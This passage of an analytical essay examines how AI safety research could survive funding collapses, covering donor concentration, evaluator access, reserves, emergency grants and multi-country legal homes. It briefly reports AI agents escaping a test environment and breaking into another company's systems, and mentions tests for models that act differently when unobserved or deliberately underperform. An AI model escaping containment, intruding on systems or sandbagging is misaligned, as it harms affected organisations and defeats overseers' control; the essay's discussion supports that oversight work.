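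The 2026 figure is much less certain than the 2025 figure. According to TNW, Berger expected Coefficient to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities chosen by GiveWell. Coefficient works on about a dozen causes, and the $1 billion forecast for AI safety would leave nothing for the others. If Coefficient gave AI safety $600 million instead, the index would be about 0.29. Longview's $350 million comes from doubling its total for the first half of the year, which would be too high if a few large gifts arrived early. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion will go to AI safety.

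Some money also appears twice. Coefficient has funded BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. These overlaps barely affect the index, because the three receiving funds account for under 2% of the 2026 total, but the table has fewer independent donors than rows.

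The omissions are larger. Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only the grants it made public. The table leaves out governments, universities, many individual donors and the Future of Life Institute, to which Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ether, gave $665 million. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may exceed all the philanthropic funding. Counting that money would make the field look less dependent on Coefficient and more dependent on the companies.

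An index for the whole field also doesn't show how exposed particular groups are. Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that many organisations got about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures. Grant decisions are concentrated too. In late 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators, who handled more than $140 million that year. A mistake or change of mind by one of them could affect a small group more than losing several minor funders would.

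### Why more funders may not be independent ones

Much of the new money expected from 2026 onwards depends on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. Giving away a tenth each year would add $37 billion to American philanthropy, and Berger uses a similar figure of $40 billion. Both figures depend on whether the two companies sell shares to the public and at what price. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, but the pledges are not legally binding.

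Suppose two funders each have a one-in-ten chance of stopping in any year. If their reasons for stopping are unrelated, the chance that both stop in the same year is about one in a hundred. If both hold mainly Anthropic shares, that chance may be close to one in ten. Adding a third funder with the same shares would hardly reduce the chance that all of them stop, although the concentration index would improve.

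Some of the older funders share this exposure. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in it. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, but its parent company, Meta, has also bet heavily on AI. A fall in AI shares could also lead AI companies to shrink their safety teams, and researchers who lost grants might then find that these companies had stopped hiring.

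TNW argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI systems would shrink just as the need for checking grew. Whether the need would grow depends on why the shares fell. The argument would fit a fall caused by a serious accident or a series of dangerous incidents, because investors would sell as the danger became clearer. If progress had stalled, there might be less to check. A price war might leave the technology as dangerous as before and the companies with less to spend on safety.

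The size of the potential funding gives the field some protection against a fall in share prices. The 2026 forecasts put AI safety philanthropy at less than 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion, so even if share prices halved, the remaining money could fund the whole field several times over if donors chose to spend it that way. Donors could also sell shares early and diversify. The greater danger is that organisations will hire staff and sign leases before the money arrives, as happened on a small scale with the Future Fund. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value after a hundred new groups had started, the field might have more money than in 2025 and still face a wave of closures.

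Funders' decisions can also be correlated because they read the same research and hire from a small pool of people. The OpenAI Foundation recruited Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease, and Berger told Semafor that the two organisations compare notes. Sharing information helps them avoid paying for the same thing twice, but also makes them more likely to lose interest in a line of work at the same time. This is part of the argument for having several large funders instead of one.

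### Researchers employed by the companies they study

AI companies employ many of the best-known safety researchers because they have the strongest models and the computing power to experiment on them. They also pay more than any university. Outside researchers can study published or open models, but the companies have stronger ones they have not released. Outsiders' results may therefore apply less and less to the most capable systems.

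A company can end a line of research without dismissing anyone, by giving its processors to another team or moving its researchers to product work. OpenAI's superalignment team had a public promise of computing power, a famous leader and a rich employer, but it lasted ten months. Unpaid salaries made the Russian state's failure to fund science easy to see, whereas an outsider would have had trouble seeing that a team's computing allowance had never arrived.

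Competition between companies gives safety researchers some protection. Anthropic took in people who had fallen out with OpenAI, and a researcher whose employer abandons safety can usually threaten to leave. This works only while the companies' interests differ. If a recession, a court ruling or a race to catch up with a rival led them all to cut safety research, the researchers would be in the position of Russia's industrial institutes, which lost most of their customers at the same time.

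### Outside evaluators need the companies' permission

Outside groups that test AI companies' models usually depend on philanthropists for money and on the companies for access. In November 2025, Coefficient granted $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a non-profit that tests models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

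The companies have since made such access more regular. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

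These arrangements are much better than a single visit, and they should give evaluators practical knowledge that nobody could get from a company's published reports. But unlike bank examiners, whose access is backed by law, evaluators depend on contracts that companies chose to sign. METR is also on both lists, so losing it would weaken scrutiny at two of the leading companies. If a company ended its agreement, METR could still pay its staff, but they would no longer be practising on the newest systems. As with the sapphire measurements, the written reports would survive, but the staff might lose their judgement about which odd results deserve another look.

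### Politics and borders

Governments affect the field by regulating or funding companies and institutes, and by deciding which researchers can enter the country. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for twelve months, on new applications to bring in skilled workers on H-1B visas, which many foreign researchers use. A large AI company can afford that for someone it wants, but a non-profit with ten staff probably can't, so the charge pushes foreign researchers towards the companies or out of the country.

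AI safety researchers are concentrated around San Francisco and London, so two governments could disrupt much of the field. Researchers could move from one to the other, and some work could continue remotely. Access to a company's unreleased models would be harder to move because of the company's security rules and American law. A hostile government could also act against researchers indirectly, by putting pressure on their employers, customers or universities. No minister was involved when the Future of Humanity Institute lost its ability to hire, and its donors could do nothing about it.

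## What would keep AI safety research going after a collapse

AI safety research could lose a large funder, a company's safety team, access to the newest models or the goodwill of a government. A fall in AI share prices could cause several of these losses at once. Organisations and donors could prepare in seven main ways, most of which would cost little compared with what the field now spends. The evidence for these ranges from one good natural experiment to a handful of case histories.

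### An emergency scheme set up in advance

An emergency grant scheme would support researchers in the weeks after a funder fails, when they have lost their pay and not yet found other work. The best evidence for such a scheme is Ganguli's finding that Soros's $500 payments more than doubled the output of scientists near the eligibility cutoff.

Soros's money took four months to arrive, which would probably be too slow for AI safety, because a good engineer can find another job sooner. A prepared scheme could pay within days if its organisers had already settled the rule for awarding grants, opened the account and decided who could start the payments. Fast Grants, a more recent example of quick funding, paid for Covid research during the pandemic. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64% of recipients said their work would not have happened without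 the money, while 32% said it had sped the work up by a few months. The organisers were asking people they had just paid, and they had no comparison group. But in May 2020 the University of California, Berkeley, reported that the NIH had not yet funded any of the university's many pandemic proposals, which makes the recipients' answers easier to believe.

The hard part is writing the eligibility rule. Counting papers worked for Soviet scientists because they published in journals, but many AI safety researchers post their work on forums or do unpublished testing. A rule based on employment might work better. Anyone paid for at least six of the last twelve months by an organisation or grant programme on an agreed list could receive three months' pay, up to a limit. The list should include training programmes, because newcomers have the fewest other sources of support, and the German dismissals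 did their most lasting damage through students and later appointees. If 400 people qualified and each received $12,000 a month, the scheme would cost $14.4 million, under 3% of what the main philanthropic funders gave the field in 2025.

The main objection is that a crude rule pays some people whose work is weak and others who would have stayed anyway. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy judged each applicant separately and still hoped to answer most of them within six weeks, so a field this small may not need a rule to move quickly. But Open Philanthropy was short of money, partly because shares in Meta had fallen, and it paused most new commitments in its AI and other long-term programmes for about a month while it decided how far to raise its funding standard. Its applicants could not know whether they would be paid. A researcher who knows on the first day that three months' pay is coming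 can turn down other offers. A selective competition can follow, as it did under Soros.

Whoever runs the scheme would have to keep its money in cash or government bonds, away from the assets of the donors whose failure it covers. Otherwise the scheme could run short just when people needed it.

A cheaper way to help would be to insure grantees against demands to repay a failed donor's grants. Grantees could then spend money they already held instead of setting it aside, and the insurer would pay only if a demand came. When a forum user suggested this in 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff said they did not expect to offer it. One drawback is that lawyers are more willing to sue someone whose insurer can pay.

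### Reserves

An organisation's runway is how long it can operate on its reserves and remaining income:

runway = reserves ÷ (spending − remaining income)

Suppose a research group spends $6 million a year and has $6 million in the bank. A funder that gave 70% of its income stops paying. The group still receives $1.8 million a year, so it loses $4.2 million a year and lasts about 17 months. If it cuts spending by a quarter at once, it loses $2.7 million a year and lasts about 27 months. Small changes to the example make a large difference:

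| Situation after losing the 70% funder | Runway |
|---|---|
| No cuts | 17 months |
| Spending cut by a quarter at once | 27 months |
| Spending cut by a quarter after six months | 23 months |
| No cuts, and half the remaining income also goes | 14 months |
| No cuts, and the group has to repay $1 million | 14 months |
| No cuts, with only $1.5 million in reserve | 4 months |

The last row is close to ordinary practice. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, financial experts usually advise charities to hold enough cash for three to six months, and nearly a quarter have less. Three months' cash would cover a late payment but not the loss of a main funder, because a large grant can take most of a year to find and negotiate.

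The direct evidence that reserves help is thin. Hoang, Maher and Nkrumah (2024), in *Examining Nonprofit Financial Condition and Resiliency Strategies in Response to COVID-19*, linked 2020 surveys of charities in Nebraska and Iowa to the charities' accounts for the year before. Charities with larger reserves and surpluses were less likely to report budget cuts, and those with more varied income were less likely to report disruption to their services. The analysis covered only 43 to 63 organisations, all of which had chosen to give their names. It measured cuts and disruption rather than survival, and the financially stronger charities may have had better managers.

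A group that holds a full year's spending in reserve has put off a year of research. Some donors also dislike reserves, and *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?* notes that charities hesitate to look too wealthy because people disapprove of hoarding. A funder can address that objection by paying for the reserve openly. The Kendeda Fund, an American foundation, awarded $8 million in matching grants to help 37 organisations start or strengthen their reserves, an average of about $216,000 each.

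Even a group with large reserves could not have waited out the Russian crisis, which lasted more than seven years. In the best case in the table, reserves last just over two years. Reserves protect a group if one funder fails while others still have money. In a general collapse, they give the group time to place people elsewhere and hand over the work.

### Several independent funders

A group with several funders can survive if one of them withdraws. Soviet science is the extreme example of lacking this protection, and the Budker Institute is the best example of its value. Research on ordinary charities is less encouraging. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager reviewed decades of it and wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly that varied income sometimes improved a charity's finances, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm. Staff have to spend time winning money from each new source and reporting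 on it. Donors may also give less to a charity that they think already has plenty.

Choi found that having varied sources of income made charities' revenue steadier in normal times but helped less in a recession. This is probably because the different sources shrink together in a recession. AI safety is more exposed to this problem because so many of its current and expected donors hold AI shares. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost more than half its market value in 2018 and again in 2022.

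Some donors hold AI shares on purpose. They expect the shares to be worth most if AI advances fast, when safety research will be most urgent, and least if progress stalls. This makes sense for part of a large fortune, but much less for an emergency fund or a group's reserves, because shares can crash while the technology keeps advancing, as internet companies' shares did after 2000.

Independence from a dominant funder can also conflict with independence from AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies, and several safety organisations have no published policy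 on gifts from those companies' staff. If most new money comes from OpenAI and Anthropic shares, the evaluators with the strictest rules will be the least able to take it and may come to depend more on Coefficient. Donations from people whose wealth has nothing to do with AI are therefore especially valuable to these evaluators.

Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees already want only a minority of their money to come from one source such as Good Ventures, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. It has also sometimes offered formal matching. Capping Good Ventures' share protects a group if Good Ventures leaves, but it doubles the loss if a smaller donor does, because a group that loses $1 million from that donor would have to give up another $1 million from Good Ventures to keep the same ratio. The group should relax the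 cap in an emergency, and it could agree on that with Good Ventures in advance.

Safety research groups can get support from several funders. FAR.AI, a safety research group founded in 2022, named resilience as one benefit of its varied funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. A group of five people would find it much harder to manage that many relationships, so small groups will probably need funders to arrange a mix of funding for them.

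### One giant funder or several large ones

Even Coefficient has called for more funders, so hardly anyone defends the present concentration of funding. People disagree about whether new donors should give through the existing organisations, which have the experience, or build others of similar size.

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, would rather have two funders of Coefficient's present size than one twice as big. He judges concentration by whether a grantee could find another main funder if its first one withdrew, and he thinks many of Coefficient's grantees could not. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can then decide whether a group survives. Lewars says he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Relying on a single funder also exposes grantees to its blind spots and to any damage to its reputation, and one funder is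 unlikely to be equally good at judging a $100 million grant and a $100,000 one.

He also thinks large grantmakers can rarely more than double their giving in a year, so if the new AI fortunes all go through Coefficient and GiveWell, much of the money will sit unspent. He concedes that new funders would poach experienced staff from the old ones, choose grants less well at first and sometimes fund the same thing twice. He acknowledges that he runs an advisory firm and a small fund, which would benefit from his advice.

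The most serious objection is that more funders make a harmful grant more likely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, and each estimates the value of the action with some error. If the action is harmful, the most optimistic person may still think it good and take it, even if everyone else decides against it.

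In their example, the true value of a project is −1, and each person's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person wrongly approves the project about 16% of the time. With four people acting independently, the chance that at least one approves is

1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50

With fifteen, it is about 93%. For AI safety, the harmful project might be doing research that speeds up dangerous capabilities or publishing a method that someone could misuse.

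Lewars replies that this is an argument for having a handful of large, professional funders, fewer than fifteen by his estimate, instead of hundreds. But in the model most of the damage has already happened by fifteen, so limiting the number isn't enough. His better reply is that funders who compare notes are hardly acting alone, while a lone funder has no equal to talk it out of a mistake. The model supports this, since five funders taking a majority vote on the same project would approve it only about 3% of the time, compared with 16% for one funder deciding alone. Even funders who never spoke could reduce the risk by raising their standards. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, four funders do best if each acts only when the estimated benefit is at least 1. That rule would lower the chance of the harmful grant from 50% to about 9%.

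Bostrom and colleagues admit that a rule against acting alone might have blocked some valuable acts, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. A majority vote on every grant would also return applicants to a single decision-maker, which defeats the purpose of having several funders. It is probably sensible for funders to consult each other only on the small share of grants that could do serious harm outside the grantee's own work. An interpretability researcher's salary, for example, doesn't need a vote. Neither side knows how common harmful grants are, and the case for having many funders is much stronger if such grants are rare.

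### Legal homes in more than one country

An organisation registered in one country can lose its tax status, its bank, its donors or its visas through decisions made there. Dubna's shared ownership and the Serbian institutes' firms in Hungary each gave some protection against this.

Such decisions now look more likely in the United States. In August 2026 the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were drawing up plans to revoke the tax-exempt status of left-leaning organisations, including Soros's Open Society Foundations. A letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) warned that, if the report was accurate, officials might be breaking the law against political interference in tax enforcement. Nobody has reported that an AI safety group was on the list.

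A charity can also lose income before any court has ruled. About a quarter of individual giving in the United States passes through donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts but a sponsoring charity makes the final decision. In *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, Simani (2026) reports that sponsors stopped gifts to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, after the Justice Department charged it with fraud. Sponsors often give charities little or no explanation. A former lawyer for one of the largest sponsors told Simani that such decisions were meant to protect the sponsor's reputation.

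A second legal home means a second board, another set of accounts and another payroll. A group of a hundred people could easily manage the extra work, but a group of ten would find it harder. The main objection is that many second homes would exist only on paper. If a British branch has two employees and gets its money from its American parent, it will close when the parent does. A useful second home needs its own bank balance, some local donors and staff who can already do the work. It can also expose a group to new liabilities, as with New Zealand's longer time limit for reclaiming FTX grants.

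### Host places agreed in advance

Host agreements would apply when a whole group closes, including a company's safety team. A university, institute or non-profit would promise to take a set number of people for, say, a year, and a donor would promise to pay for them. The closest precedent is the Landau Institute's joint centre in Israel, which grew out of contacts made before the Soviet collapse.

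The arrival of Soviet mathematicians hurt young American mathematicians, so each position for a displaced researcher has to be added to existing ones and funded separately. Star analysts did better when teammates moved with them, so a host that takes only a well-known researcher may get less than it expects. The hosting agreement should cover teams, including junior members.

An agreement to host researchers costs little, mostly for lawyers' and administrators' time, but hosting them is expensive. Ten people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $2.5 million for a year, and donors would have to reserve that money or accept that the promise might fail. The main objection is that a general collapse hits hosts and guests together, as Harvard's hiring freeze showed, so hosts might be unable to keep the promise. Agreements with hosts in other countries would help, but the guests would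 need visas. Lawyers can prepare some of that paperwork beforehand.

AI companies could also host safety researchers, as Anthropic in effect did for people leaving OpenAI. But the work would then depend on the company's priorities, and the company might decide what the researchers could publish.

### Exchanges that let a second group repeat key methods

As the sapphire measurements showed, a second group may need more than publications to repeat a method. An exchange programme would enable at least two groups to use each important method, so that it would stay in use if one of them closed.

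In AI safety, an exchange might work as follows. One group has a method for testing whether a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. A member of another group spends two weeks there, running the test on a model whose results are already known. The visitor goes home and repeats it on a second model without help, and the two groups compare results. If they disagree, they look for a step nobody wrote down, such as throwing out runs in which the model misread the task. The exchange takes a few weeks of two people's time and some computing. But if each group has only one skilled user of each important method, those weeks come from the busiest people in the field.

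Exchanges would also take up time that skilled users could spend on new methods, which may matter more. The sapphire technique stayed useful for decades, whereas a test built for one generation of AI models may be of little use for the next. Much AI research is also in code that another group can run exactly as written, so it probably has fewer hidden steps than a crystal measurement. Exchanges should therefore concentrate on judgement that carries over from one model to another, such as how to tell a model that cannot do a task from one that is deliberately underperforming.

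Confidentiality is a harder problem. METR's staff inside Anthropic may learn a lot that they can't share with colleagues elsewhere. Companies could let evaluators from two organisations work together on the same model, which would spread skills without anyone publishing anything.

### Copies of code, data and models

Keeping copies protects researchers from losing files when a group closes and from losing access when a company withdraws a model. The Soviet radiation code survived because its author took it abroad, but the Eliava Institute's collection also needed staff to keep it useful.

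Running an AI model costs far more than storing it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running it means loading all of it into the fast memory of AI chips, which takes 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a year of continuous use costs about $550,000. An archive of models with no computing budget would be like a Russian institute with no reagents. Donors who pay for copies should therefore also pay for some hours on a shared cluster, and somebody should periodically test that the old code still runs.

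Outsiders can copy only released models, so their archives would lack the companies' strongest ones. If a company retired an older model, outsiders might also be unable to repeat experiments on it. Companies might agree to deposit retired models with a government institute or another trusted holder, which would run approved experiments without sharing the files. They have good reason to hesitate, because each extra copy could be stolen. Theft is also a risk for some safety data, such as collections of prompts that make models give dangerous answers. The dangerous material should not be copied widely, and two or three well-guarded copies would probably be enough.

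### How far the analogy holds

AI safety researchers have much better outside options than Soviet scientists had. Soros's payments had no significant effect on whether scientists stayed in research in Moscow, where other jobs paid better, so small stipends would probably retain few people in San Francisco. Giving each researcher about a year's pay, as Soros did in 1993, would be very expensive. The $14 million he gave to 28,000 Soviet scientists would pay 70 researchers $200,000 each, or perhaps 160 after adjusting for inflation.

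Many safety researchers, however, have already turned down a better-paid job. Someone who earns $200,000 at a non-profit and could have had $500,000 at an AI company seems to value the work, or the employer's independence, at $300,000 a year or more. To keep that person, a grant only has to restore the salary they had already accepted, not match the company's offer. Three months at full pay should therefore keep more people than the same money spread over a year, though it would do little to keep those who were already undecided.

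The cause of the collapse also matters. If one funder failed during a boom, companies would quickly hire the people it had supported, and some would continue safety research there. If AI shares crashed, companies might stop hiring, and researchers would be more like the scientists outside Moscow, whom a modest payment kept in research. Grants would then be most effective when donors had the least to give, which is another reason to set the money aside early.

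The need for computing weakens the analogy more for some kinds of work than for others. Theory and policy research need little computing and could continue on salaries alone, much as the Landau Institute's theorists kept working, but experiments on large models could not. Those experimenters would be more like the Russian biochemists who kept their posts but had no reagents. An emergency scheme that paid only salaries would leave them in the same position, so it should include computing time from the start.

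The field is also young. Most of the people who devised its methods are still working, so a lost technique would be easier to recover than one whose last users had retired. But its youth also means that no institution like the Academy would support staff through bad years, and that few groups have trained enough students to rebuild after losing their leaders.

Many people in and around the leading AI companies expect very capable AI within a few years. If they are right, a recovery like Belgrade's, where physicists came back many years after the war, would be too late to matter. Measures that prevent a gap, such as reserves and a ready grant scheme, would then matter more relative to training people who will lead laboratories in 2040. Reserves would also have a bigger drawback, since money held back may miss the years when it could do the most good. If AI develops more slowly, the German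 evidence about lost students applies fully. Nobody can be sure how fast AI will develop, so it would be reckless to protect senior staff by closing the training programmes, which are a cheap part of the field.

The findings about earlier contacts and intact teams depend much less on pay or timelines. A group that already knows who would host it, who else would fund it and who can repeat its methods will get help faster than one that starts looking after the money has gone. If anything, AI safety needs these arrangements more than Soviet physics did, because its researchers can find other jobs within weeks.

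AI agents weaken the lesson that losing people is the worst loss. They had no equivalent in 1992, and they now complete some research tasks unaided. A group that lost half its engineers might keep well over half its output if agents ran the routine experiments. Agents also work in software that can log every command, so a successor could see exactly what they did, which was never true of the sapphire measurements.

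The best agents run on models that AI companies control, so a safety group that replaced its staff with agents would depend on those companies for its labor as well as for the models it studies. The companies could raise prices, withdraw access or change the models. Evaluators would also be using a company's product to check that company's other products, and an unreliable agent might miss the faults they were looking for. A group can limit these risks by keeping its main procedures running on its own copy of an open model, even if the results are slower or worse. It should also have people regularly redo some of the agents' experiments, because a researcher who has stopped doing experiments may not notice when an agent gets one wrong.
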